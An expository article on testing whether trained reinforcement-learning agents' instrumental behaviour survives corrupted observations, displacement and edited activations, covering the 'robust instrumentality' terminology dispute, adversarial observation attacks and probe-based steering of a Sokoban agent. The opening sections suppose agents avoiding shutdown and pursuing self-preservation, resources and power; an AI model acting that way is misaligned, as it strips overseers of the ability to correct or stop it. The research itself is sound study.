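# Testing whether a trained agent's instrumental behaviour survives perturbed inputs and internal states, and how this differs from robustness across environments

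## Instrumental behaviour and two meanings of "robust"

Instrumental behaviour is behaviour that occurs because it helps bring about some further end. For example, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) observes that someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible will probably start by driving to the nearest airport. Similarly, an artificial agent may avoid shutdown even if it places no value on staying on, because most tasks go better if it is still running.

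Researchers often ask whether instrumental behaviour is robust, but they use the word in two senses. Some are asking whether a particular trained agent keeps behaving instrumentally when someone corrupts its observations or memory. Others are asking whether the behaviour reappears when a new agent has a different goal or environment. Behaviour that is robust in one sense may not be robust in the other.

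### A corridor with a key and a chest

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. The environment is everything that determines which situations and rewards follow from the agent's actions. It is standardly modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a rule for which state follows each action in each state, and a reward function that assigns numbers to what happens. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most definitions add a discount rate between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The example below has no discount rate and simply adds up the rewards.

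Seven cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 7. The agent starts in cell 3. A key lies in cell 1, a locked door stands between cells 5 and 6, and a chest stands in cell 7. Opening the chest earns 20 and ends the run. Each step costs 1, and standing still costs nothing. The agent picks up the key by stepping into its cell, and with the key it can walk through the door. A sign in cell 3 shows, at the start only, which cell holds the key. After that the agent observes nothing but the number of the cell it is in. (Suppose also that it learned in many such corridors, with the key sometimes in one cell and sometimes in another. Otherwise it would have no use for the sign.)

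The best plan is to walk two steps left to the key and then six steps right to the chest, which takes 8 steps and gives a score of 20 − 8 = 12. The key itself earns nothing, and fetching it takes the agent away from the chest and adds four steps to the straight walk from cell 3 to cell 7. Fetching the key is therefore instrumental, because it is worthwhile only when the door is locked.

The walk also shows how an observation differs from a state. The agent observes the same "2" each time it passes through cell 2, but it should go left on the first visit and right on the second. The true state includes whether the agent has the key, but the observation doesn't, so the corridor is strictly a *partially observable* MDP. The agent needs memory to tell the two visits apart. A policy with no memory does the same thing in cell 2 on every visit, so it shuttles between cells 1 and 2 for ever, unless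 it chooses at random and gets lucky.

This kind of memory is part of the agent's internal state, which is everything the policy computes or carries forward internally. A recurrent network's memory is the list of numbers it passes from each step to the next. Internal state also includes activations, the numbers a network's layers compute as they turn an observation into an action.

### What a test can measure

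Watching the agent walk to cell 1 does not show that the walk is instrumental. The reference entry *instrumental convergence* defines an instrumental strategy as a policy that someone selects *because* they expect it to achieve a later state, and a single run does not reveal the reason for the selection. Different agents could take the same eight steps. One fetches the key in order to open the chest. Another has memorised the sequence left, left, right, right and so on for corridors with this sign. A third has learned two separate ends in training, holding keys and opening chests.

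Training could plausibly produce the third agent. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that agents trained in rich enough environments, on hard enough objectives, would come to pursue self-preservation, resources and power as ends in themselves. Agents that pursue these things would score better, so training would favour them even if they never worked out that the things are useful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, returns to the idea and argues that goals that bring reward across many training tasks will probably also be useful means after training, for roughly the same reasons. An agent may therefore behave the same way whether it pursues something as a means or as an end, so a test has to distinguish the two.

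Three things are open to measurement:

1. Whether the agent pursues the subgoal. In the corridor this is the share of runs in which it reaches the key.
2. Whether it then uses the subgoal for the end, by taking the key through the door and opening the chest. The fair count here covers only the runs in which the agent got the key. Otherwise a failure to fetch it counts twice.
3. Whether pursuit stops once the subgoal is useless. If the door stands open from the start, an agent that cares only about the chest should ignore the key and walk straight there, for a score of 16.

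All of the agents just described can score 12 in the ordinary corridor, so the total score is a poor substitute for these measurements. The agent with the memorised route and the agent that values keys for their own sake both pass the tests of pursuit and use, and fail only when the door is open.

That makes the third measurement the most informative, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, because a subgoal should count as useless only if it is useless given the information the agent has. From cell 3 the agent cannot see whether the door is open. If it has no other information about the door, fetching the key is sensible, and the experimenter would be wrong to mark it down. A fair test would put the information on the sign, but an agent that never met such a sign in training may fail the test because it does not understand the sign. The same care applies when the experimenter has tampered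 with memory. If the agent has the key but its record of the key has been erased, it may walk back to cell 1. This looks like pursuit of a useless subgoal, but it is the right move for an agent that is trying to reach the chest and has no record of a key.

### The dispute over the word

The two meanings of "robust" came into conflict in an argument about terminology. The background is a thesis usually called instrumental convergence. It holds that certain means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help an agent towards a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so a broad variety of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the thesis widely known, developing an earlier observation by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The entry *instrumental convergence* illustrates it with a huge alien machine strung with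 superconducting cables. An observer could recognise the machine as the product of advanced technology without any idea of its purpose, because many possible purposes would call for something like it.

Alex Turner, who led the paper with the airport example, thought "convergence" was the wrong word because the thesis involves no limit and no process that converges on anything. He proposed "robust instrumentality" instead. An action is instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve it, and robustly instrumental when it helps achieve many objectives.

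The proposal met difficulties in early 2021, in the comments under the post where Ngo had made his argument about ends. Ngo's main aim in the post was to separate claims about the training processes that might produce artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human intellectual work) from claims about the resulting systems. He therefore restated Bostrom's thesis as a claim about training, that a wide range of training environments will lead to agents that pursue certain convergent goals, and called it the training convergence thesis. Turner feared the name would mislead outsiders, because many things converge during training and because "convergence" suggests that the tendency persists in the limit of training, which may be false. He proposed "robust instrumentality thesis", with a tag showing whether the claim was about training or optimal behaviour.

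Ngo replied that "robust" was just as misleading. Turner disagreed, because it seemed to him the natural word for robustness to changes in an AI's initial design, such as a different objective function, and to the choice of environment.

Ngo then pointed out that "robust instrumentality" could mean either that the trait is hard to remove from an agent that has it, or that agents would come to have the trait from many starting points. Turner meant the second, but Ngo thought the grammar suggested the first. His example was the sentence "life on earth is very robust". Most people would take it to mean that life, now that it exists, would be hard to wipe out, and very few would take it to mean that life would probably have arisen under a wide range of initial conditions.

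The other ambiguity concerns what is supposed to emerge. "Instrumentality" sounds like a general tendency to reason from ends to means. Bostrom makes the stronger claim that agents will usually adopt certain specific means. In the corridor, an agent that would fetch a key for a locked door, pull a lever for a gate and wait for a drawbridge shows the general tendency. It is a further claim that agents with all sorts of goals would end up wanting keys, and whether they would depends on how many of the things worth having are behind locked doors.

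Turner answered that optimal actions do not emerge, because an action is either optimal for a given reward function or not. He granted that claims about training are different. For instance, image-recognition networks tend to develop edge detectors, units that respond to edges in a picture, and he doubted that it made sense to call those robustly instrumental for a given network and dataset.

Ngo usually took "robust" to mean something like "stable under perturbations". Changing the environment and then finding the new optimal policy seemed to him a rather unnatural perturbation to have in mind. He said most people in machine learning would more naturally think of perturbing an agent's inputs or its state and seeing whether it still behaved instrumentally. He suggested "ubiquitous instrumentality" as a more accurate name, though he admitted it wasn't pretty.

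Turner clarified that he had meant to hold the environment fixed and vary only the reward function. He wanted to know how likely a particular action is to be the best one in a particular state, which he formally calls optimality probability. In the corridor, this means keeping the cells, the key and the door where they are, assigning rewards at random, and measuring how often it is best to start by going left.

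This corrects Ngo's description but doesn't really answer his objection. Each new reward function calls for a new optimal policy, so there is still no single agent whose behaviour survives a disturbance. The misunderstanding came partly from the word "environment". Ngo's post followed the reinforcement learning convention that the environment produces both observations and rewards, which makes a new reward function a new environment. Turner and colleagues start from what they call a rewardless MDP, made up of states, actions, a transition rule and a discount rate, so that they can vary the reward separately. Turner had also changed his position slightly, since his first defence of "robust" had included choice of environment as well as choice of objective.

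An agent has perturbation robustness if a single trained policy keeps behaving instrumentally when its observations or internal state are disturbed. Instrumental behaviour has environment-choice robustness if it appears again in a different environment, where the environment includes the rewards, after someone solves for the optimal policy there or trains a new one. Solving and training can give different results. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks, so a theorem about optimal policies does not establish what a trained network will do.

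Ngo offered his remark about machine-learning researchers as an impression, without evidence, and usage in AI safety is less consistent than he suggested. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) applies "robustly aligned" to a trained system that is an optimiser and whose objective matches the training objective across data distributions, including ones absent from training. In the paper's toy example, an agent learned to find the door in mazes where every door happened to be red. If the doors were blue, it might still go to the door, or it might look for red things instead. This is robustness of a trait, as Ngo's reading of the word requires, but the test changes the maze, not the agent's eyesight or memory. Such cases fit neither definition, because they put an already trained policy in a new environment.

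The sharpest difference between the two meanings is whether the same policy persists through the change. This is usually easy to establish. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* notes that training modifies a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network computes, whereas the parameters often stay fixed in deployment. It is harder to establish for a system that keeps learning in use. If the corridor agent kept training while an experimenter falsified its sign, it might stop relying on signs, and the test would end with a different policy than it started with.

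"Robust instrumentality" did not catch on. Ngo agreed that the original term was flawed, but warned that Bostrom had so many readers that changing one of his core terms would confuse many people for quite a while. Turner expected little difficulty, but he later went back to the old terminology in his own writing. He settled on "convergently instrumental", which he prefers to "instrumentally convergent" because the instrumentality, not the agent, converges in some sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* keeps "instrumental convergence thesis", and so does *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper which argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

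Ngo's alternative is also ambiguous. An agent's "state" can mean what it holds in memory or the situation it is in. Turner used the second meaning a few lines later when he wrote of an action being optimal at a given state. Experimenters test both. In the corridor, one experimenter might erase the agent's record of having picked up the key, and another might move the agent from cell 2, before it has reached the key, to cell 4. The moved agent still has a correct record that it lacks the key, and it can see from the cell number that it has moved, so it has the information it needs to turn left and try again. The agent with the erased record can't tell from the cell number that it has the key, because the number is the same either way.

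## Corrupting observations and displacing the agent mid-task

In the standard test of perturbation robustness, the experimenter freezes a trained agent's parameters, so that the policy cannot adapt to the test, and records how the agent behaves with accurate observations. The agent then repeats the task while the experimenter slightly changes each observation before it reaches the policy. This leaves the environment unchanged, so an agent in cell 2 of the corridor that reads "3" is still in cell 2, and a step to the left still takes it to the key. Over enough runs to average out chance, any difference between the two sets of behaviour comes from how the policy responded to the false readings.

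### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this test its usual formal description, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP. One is an adversary. The other is a set B(s) for each state s, which contains the states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. A step goes like this:

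1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks some s′ from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent takes an action a with probability π(a | s′), as its policy π would if it really were in s′.
4. The reward and the next state follow from a and the true state s.

B(s) is usually a small neighbourhood of s in which no measurement is off by more than a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. Without such a limit, the adversary could show the agent anything, and the test would be trivial.

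For a frozen policy, the worst that any adversary can do is well defined. Let V(s) be the total reward the agent can still expect from s when the adversary does as much harm as it can. Then

V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s′) Σᵤ p(u | s, a) [R(s, a, u) + γV(u)]

where u runs over the possible next states, p(u | s, a) is the probability of reaching u, R is the reward and γ is the discount rate. The false state s′ appears only inside the policy. Everything else in the formula uses s.

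Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss of expected reward is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false observation can cause. With a discount rate of 0.99, the constant is almost 20,000 times the largest single reward, so the bound rules nothing out unless those probabilities change by less than about one percentage point. It has mainly been used to motivate a training method that penalises the policy for acting differently on nearby observations.

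The theorem also reveals a weakness in the test, because a policy that ignores its observations loses no reward, whatever the adversary shows it. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the adversary reduces the best policy's reward to zero by making states look like one another, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. The corridor agent with a memorised route would likewise pass any test that falsified only the cell numbers. Robustness to false observations is therefore poor evidence of instrumental behaviour unless something else shows that the agent uses its observations.

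### Random noise and the worst case

An experimenter can draw the false observation at random or search for the one that does the most harm, and the results can differ greatly. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, controlled simulated walking bodies. The two-legged Walker2d scored about 4,620 when undisturbed and 4,480 under random noise, but only 914 under the strongest attack with the same limit on perturbation size. The Humanoid's average score was slightly higher with noise than without it, but fell from about 5,270 to 884 under attack. Tests with noise alone would have made both agents look robust. Image-based agents can be even more fragile. One that won every point at the video game Pong lost every point under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

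Most searches for the worst case use gradients. An experimenter who can see inside the network can compute the direction in which a small change to the input most increases some measure of harm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the simplest method takes one step in that direction, while stronger ones take many small steps and stay within the budget. The measure of harm varies between attacks. One attack uses the agent's own estimate of how good each action is and looks for the observation that triggers the action rated worst, so it fails if that estimate is bad. Zhang and colleagues added two attacks that don't depend on the agent's estimate. The first looks for the observation that changes the action most, whether or not the change does any damage. The second, called robust Sarsa, learns a new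 estimate of the frozen policy's action values from its behaviour.

All of these attacks look for the worst observation one step at a time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, treating the frozen agent as part of its environment and giving it the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary can therefore plan several steps ahead, and it needs no access to the agent's network. On the four-legged Ant, reward fell from 5,687 undisturbed to 5,261 under random noise, 268 under the earlier robust Sarsa attack, which made the body stop, and −872 under the learned adversary, which made it run backwards.

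An experimenter interested in subgoals could reward the adversary for every run in which the agent never reaches the key, rather than for lowering the agent's total reward. This would be a search for the worst case of the behaviour being studied. The experiments described here did not do this.

Fragile networks are only part of the problem. The 2021 paper includes a small grid world with traps and a target, where the agent uses no neural network and follows an exactly optimal policy from a table. An adversary that can misreport the agent's position by one cell repeatedly drives it into a trap. A policy with memory almost entirely defeats the same adversary, presumably because it can check each reading against earlier ones. But memory alone did not help the walking agents much. A recurrent Ant trained in the ordinary way still fell to −513.

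Training against the disturbance did help. Early attempts fed attacked observations to the agent during training, and often produced agents that could barely walk even when undisturbed. The smoothness penalty worked better, as did training the agent and a learned adversary in turns. With both methods and a recurrent network, the 2021 Ant still scored 3,765 under the strongest attack available.

A figure like that should be dated, because an attack gives only an upper limit on what the agent would earn in the true worst case, and a better attack may lower it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that the first defences built on the state-adversarial MDP did not hold up against stronger attacks. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings which make a learned adversary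 strongest against one agent are often useless against another, so an agent can look robust because nobody tuned the attack to it. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead seeks a guaranteed minimum performance, which no better attack could undercut.

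Robust training also now takes fewer resources. The method of Andam and colleagues reweights the runs that ordinary training has already produced to estimate what the agent would have earned under attack, so it needs no extra experience or second network. It outperformed the older methods in their tests. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 17 robust algorithms against 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew, and the type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. As of 2026, robust training therefore does not replace testing the particular agent.

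### A task with intermediate steps

The walking bodies earn reward for moving forward, so they have no separate subgoal to lose. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) uses two small grid worlds that come closer to testing instrumental behaviour. In CookieWorld, the agent moves between three rooms and sees only the one it is in. No cookie exists until the agent presses a button in one room, which makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two. Eating the cookie earns 1. Pressing the button earns nothing, so it is instrumental in the same way as fetching the key. In SymbolWorld, a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, appears in the first room and tells the agent which symbol to go to and in which room. Reaching the right symbol earns 1, and reaching a wrong one earns −1.

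These agents track the task with a reward machine, a small diagram of stages such as "button not yet pressed" and "cookie somewhere". A separate labelling function reports events like "button pressed" or "in the green room", and each report can move the machine to another stage. The agent has learned a different set of action values for each stage, so a single false report can affect its behaviour long afterwards.

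For each world, Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents without noise and gave them correct, hand-made reward machines. They then corrupted the reports, so that at a noise level of 30%, each report had a 30% chance of losing one event or having it swapped for a random one. Runs that lasted 500 steps without success counted as failures.

| Noise level | CookieWorld: success | CookieWorld: steps to success | SymbolWorld: success | SymbolWorld: steps to success |
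|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35.8 | 100% | 18.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 36.0 | 99.9% | 18.6 |
| 10% | 84.2% | 37.2 | 99.3% | 19.1 |
| 30% | 61.4% | 41.4 | 96.6% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 45.2% | 45.0 | 92.9% | 22.4 |

In CookieWorld the success rate fell by more than half, while successful runs became only about a quarter longer. Agents mostly either finished the task in near-normal time or never finished it, as one would expect if the damage came from lasting errors about the stage of the task. For example, an agent whose machine wrongly registers a button press may go looking for a cookie that does not exist.

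Noise barely reduced performance in SymbolWorld, which Nodari and Cerutti attribute partly to its larger number of possible events and its more deterministic structure. Timing also matters, because noise sends the agent to the wrong place only if it hits the first report of the instruction and turns it into a different valid instruction, which random noise seldom does. When that happens, the run fails even if no more noise follows. Every SymbolWorld failure ended at a wrong symbol after about as many steps as a success takes, so the agent's skill was intact but it was carrying out the wrong task.

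This makes the small drop in SymbolWorld less reassuring, since a deliberate attacker could choose when to interfere. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops such attacks, which "blind" the agent by withholding event reports. It also notes that the labelling function can be treated as part of the agent or as external to it. The same corruption in these experiments therefore counts as disturbing the agent's internal processing if the function is part of the agent, and its observations if it is not.

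### Disturbances on both sides of the agent

A more recent set of tests separates disturbances to the agent from disturbances to its environment. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) tested 21 frozen agents that controlled a simulated two-legged body called HalfCheetah, each under eight conditions, for a total of 168 trials. Five conditions disturbed the agent by adding random noise of 1% or 3% to its observations, or of 1%, 3% or 4% to its actions. The other three disturbed the environment with a push on the torso of 5 or 10 newtons, or with gravity at 110% of normal. Each trial had 50 episodes, and the disturbance began at the fifteenth.

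The disturbances tested whether a monitor would detect them. A monitor that tracked reward, and raised an alarm when reward moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average, detected 44.0% of them. Hafez and colleagues proposed a different signal, which measures how well observations and actions together predict what happens next, as a share of the total uncertainty in observations, actions and outcomes. Monitoring this signal and three related quantities detected 89.3%.

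The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because it had four chances to raise an alarm and reward had only one. Individually, the four quantities detected between 69% and 73% of disturbances. The study doesn't separately test how often they raise false alarms on undisturbed agents, and it uses only one environment. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026), reports the same detection rates and adds that they exclude agents whose behaviour was unstable before the disturbance began. Detecting a disturbance also doesn't show that the agent copes badly with it, because noise can make observations harder to predict even while the agent performs as well as before.

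Still, in more than half of the trials the disturbance never pushed reward outside its normal range. The sorting is also useful, although its categories do not match the two meanings of "robust". Observation noise clearly tests perturbation robustness. Heavier gravity puts an already trained policy in a changed environment, so it fits neither meaning, like the maze with blue doors. The push leaves gravity and the agent's senses as they were in training, but moves the agent somewhere its own actions were not taking it.

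### Moving the agent

Displacement tests generalise that push. The experimenter moves the agent or rearranges something around it, but leaves its observations accurate, so false readings can't explain a failure.

The best-known early study is *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Its agents played Amidar, a video game in which the player moves along a grid of line segments, earns reward the first time they cross each segment, and has to avoid five enemies. The paper distinguishes states the agent meets when it follows its own policy, states it could have reached by acting differently, and states that no sequence of actions could have produced from the normal start. To test the second kind, the researchers had the agent take over partway through games begun by people or other agents, or after 10 or 20 random moves. To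 test the third, they built their own version of the game, in which they could start the player on a random tile, fill in a few segments in advance, add a segment, or shift or remove enemies.

Small changes greatly reduced the agent's performance. With a single segment filled in beforehand, one agent's reward fell by a factor of ten, although it was if anything closer to finishing the level. The worst results came with filled segments and random starting tiles, where the agent mostly stood still and often lost the game without crossing a single segment. Crossing a filled segment earns nothing and only helps the agent reach others, so a board with filled segments requires a little instrumental behaviour. But standing still is such a complete breakdown that it doesn't show whether the agent had a specific problem with using means to reach ends.

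These were image-based agents from 2018, all trained from one fixed starting position, so their failure is not good evidence of what trained agents can do now. The same paper found that beginning each training game with 50 random moves was a partial remedy, nearly doubling what agents earned from most of the unfamiliar states. *Explore-Go* (2024) later argued that training on more of the states an agent can reach also helps in states it can't. The more recent *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) makes the test adversarial by looking for harmful changes to the situation in which the agent starts. It says that no existing robust-training algorithm had been designed against such changes.

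A navigation experiment provides an example of successful recovery. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained networks on a task that macaques had also learned. A target appears on the ground for 0.3 seconds, up to four metres away, and the subject has to steer to the remembered place and stop within 65 centimetres of it. Because there are no landmarks, the subject can track its position only by adding up its own movements, which it perceives imprecisely. They then froze the trained networks and added a one-second push that moved and turned the subject as it steered. The strongest pushes matched the subject's top speed.

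The result is informative because each trial was compared with where the agent would have ended up if it had issued the same commands as in an undisturbed run. An agent that merely replayed its commands would have drifted in the direction of the push. The trained networks corrected for the push to varying degrees. The best had separate modules for estimating the situation and judging how good an action was, and their errors were about as small as the monkeys'.

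### Why a new route is better evidence

An agent that repeats its old route under noisy observations may be heading for the subgoal, replaying stored moves, or following a fixed habit in each familiar place. Moving the agent to a position where the old moves fail can distinguish these explanations. Replayed moves take it to the wrong place and habits fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but an agent whose actions depend on the subgoal's location can head there from the new position.

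*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* applies this reasoning to the surroundings. Rats, people and artificial agents first crossed a complete floor of 100 sections. The experimenters then removed sections to block the direct route to a hidden goal, so repeating the old route could not succeed. They used 25 such layouts, with ten trials on each. For an agent that keeps learning, the first trial on each layout is the most informative, because by the tenth the agent may have learned the detour.

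The Amidar agents trained with random opening moves recovered better, but their training had already taken them off the usual path, so they may have learned a separate response for each of many positions. A new route is stronger evidence of instrumental behaviour when the experimenter knows that training didn't cover it.

The second is that an agent that treats keys as an end in themselves will also return to the key. The experimenter can test for this by moving the agent beyond the locked door without the key. If it walks on to the chest, the key was probably a means. If it turns back, the key may have become an end, or the unfamiliar situation may have confused the agent.

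### What a fall in reward leaves open

Most of these studies rely on total reward or success rate, neither of which shows what went wrong. An agent that scores 0 in CookieWorld may never have pressed the button, meaning it lost the subgoal. It may have pressed the button but been unable to find its way to the cookie, which is a loss of skill. Or it may have pressed the button and stopped heading for the cookie, meaning its end goal no longer governed what it did. Nodari and Cerutti's figures cannot distinguish these cases, because every failed run in CookieWorld has the same entry, 500 steps and no reward. They could say more about SymbolWorld only because they also knew where the failed runs ended.

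Reward may also stay high when the instrumental behaviour has not survived the perturbation, because the task tolerates errors or because the agent has found a way to reach the final goal without the subgoal.

The easiest remedy is to count pursuit and use of the subgoal separately, as in the corridor. Here that means counting how often the agent presses the button and how often it then reaches the cookie. Recording the path also helps, since it distinguishes an agent that stands still from one that walks to the wrong room. Some current studies report several outcomes. *CLI-PPO*, on robot navigation, reports success, reward, path efficiency and collisions separately. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) counts how often an attack changes the chosen action. This locates the first wrong move, though many changed actions do no harm.

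A fall in reward may also just mean that the new situation is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained fresh agents in each altered version of Amidar. Those trained with random starting tiles earned 90% as much as the original agent did in the normal game, so difficulty doesn't explain the original agent's collapse there. But agents trained with some enemies removed earned only 14% as much, so this comparison can't show that the altered game was winnable. They also compared the reward each agent predicted with the reward it got. In unfamiliar states the prediction was always too high, so the agents that stood still were not doing so because they correctly predicted that no reward was left.

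The experimenter has to look inside the network to tell whether an agent misjudged its situation or controlled its movement badly. In the navigation study, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear readout to estimate the agent's position from its recurrent memory. Stronger pushes made these estimates less accurate, and trials with larger estimation errors tended to end further from the target. This suggests that much of the failure came from losing track of position. The researchers then gave the weaker kind of agent a standard statistical filter for estimating its position. It recovered better than before, but still not as well as the best networks, so poor steering caused part of its failure.

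The experimenter can also stop corrupting the observations halfway through a run, a check that needs no access to the network. If the agent returns to the subgoal, the false observations misled it only while they lasted. If it continues to the wrong symbol, as the SymbolWorld agents would, the error is stored in its memory and correct observations no longer fix it.

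## Editing the memory and activations of game-playing agents

The SymbolWorld agents went to the wrong symbol because one false report had left a lasting error in their record of the task. If the policy is a neural network, the experimenter can skip the false report and write the error directly into the network's memory or activations. This tests the half of perturbation robustness that concerns internal states. It is harder to do well because the experimenter has to know what the numbers in the network represent. Adding random noise doesn't require this knowledge, but if the agent then fails, the experimenter can't tell what the noise damaged.

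### Reading a plan and rewriting it

The usual solution is a probe, a simple model that someone trains to read a concept from a network's activations. An experiment with a probe has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent many times, recording its activations at each step and what it went on to do.
2. Train the probe to predict the later behaviour from the earlier activations.
3. In a new run, change the activations until the probe reads a different plan.
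4. Check whether the agent carries out the plan that the probe now reads.

Without the last two steps, the experiment shows only that the information is present. The corridor agent turns round soon after it starts walking left, so a probe could predict the turn from any activation that registers walking left, even if the network has not planned anything. If the network uses the information the probe reads, changing that information should change the agent's behaviour.

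Most probes are linear. For each possible reading, such as "the box will go up", the probe has a list of weights p, one for each activation in the list h. The reading's score is h·p, the sum of each activation times its weight, and the probe outputs the reading with the highest score.

The simplest way to change a reading is additive steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the edited list, v is a list of the same length that sets the direction of the change, and α is a number that sets its strength. A negative α reverses the direction. The vector v can be the probe's weights, or the difference between activations recorded in two situations, such as a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. The change is the same size whatever the network was already computing, so it may be too weak in one situation and too strong in another.

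Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used an edit that adapts to the current activations:

h′ = h + p̂ max(0, α − h·p), with p̂ = p/‖p‖²

Here α is the probe score the experimenter wants, and α − h·p is how far the current score falls below it. The max leaves the activations unchanged if the score is already at least α. Dividing by ‖p‖², the sum of the squared probe weights, makes the score rise by exactly the missing amount.

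Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1, 0.5), and the weights are p = (3, 4). The score is 3 + 2 = 5. Reaching α = 30 takes another 25, and ‖p‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, so the edit adds (3, 4) exactly once. The result is h′ = (4, 4.5), which scores 12 + 18 = 30. This is the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that reaches that score. A small change is desirable because training did not include edited activations, and a large change may make the network malfunction.

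### A recurrent Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues used a version with four boxes and four targets in a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. The player loses 0.1 for each step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. Walking round to the far side of a box or pushing it most of the way to a target earns no reward, so nearly everything a good player does between targets is instrumental.

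The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which run three times for every move. It was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for 2 billion steps and has no built-in planning procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 192 numbers for each square, so the same probe can be applied to every square. The box-direction probe predicts which way a box will next move from a square, if any box will, and the agent-direction probe predicts which way the agent will next leave the square. Two further probes predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

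The researchers measured the probes' accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 100. They made edits in 24,000 cases drawn from difficult levels and counted how often the agent's move changed as intended. They also computed a best-case figure, which counts a case as a success if the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions.

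| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked: average | Edits that worked: best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box-direction probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing with it often worked. But a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether edits with it will work. The next-box probe was slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe, and edits with either rarely changed anything.

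Later work on the same network suggests that much of the apparent robustness of the agent's choice of path to interference came from a poor probe. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the network stores its plan in particular channels. A channel is a grid of activations with one number for each square of the board, and one of them might be active wherever a box is going to move right. Editing these channels directly raised the best-case success rate from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own path. The researchers think the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. The 53.2% figure probably still understates how much the agent-path channels control its moves, because they affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when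 it was.

A failed edit is weak evidence of robustness, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong numbers. A successful edit can also be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels that pass the next move to the network's output, and succeeded 99.7% of the time. But editing so close to the output amounts to making the move for the agent, much like pushing it, and may leave its longer plan unchanged.

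### Dead ends and second thoughts

The 2024 study has two findings that bear more directly on instrumental behaviour.

Edits to the direction of a box mostly failed when they would have led to an obvious dead end. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box would later have to come off the wall to reach the target. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case figure because some of the three alternative directions may ruin the level. But the gap between 49.3% and 82.5% doesn't show how much of the failure came from dead ends, since giving an edit three chances would raise its success rate anyway.

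If an edit can make the agent take a detour but not a push that would ruin its chance of completing the level, the agent's moves depend on their consequences, as one would expect of instrumental behaviour. An agent running on stored habits would follow or ignore an edit regardless of how it affected the level.

The researchers also found that if an edit gave the agent a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it after the edit ended. In an almost empty level, they edited the box's planned direction for the first four steps, and the agent pushed the box along the roundabout route they had chosen. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route.

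In another level, a single box stood next to a target and the agent had two equally good paths. Without an edit, it took three steps right, came back and went left. A single edit on the first step, in favour of either path, made it follow that path. The edit's effect lasted here because no other plan was better, whereas it faded in the earlier level, where one was. An agent that keeps improving its plan would behave this way, but the evidence comes from two hand-made levels and two different probes.

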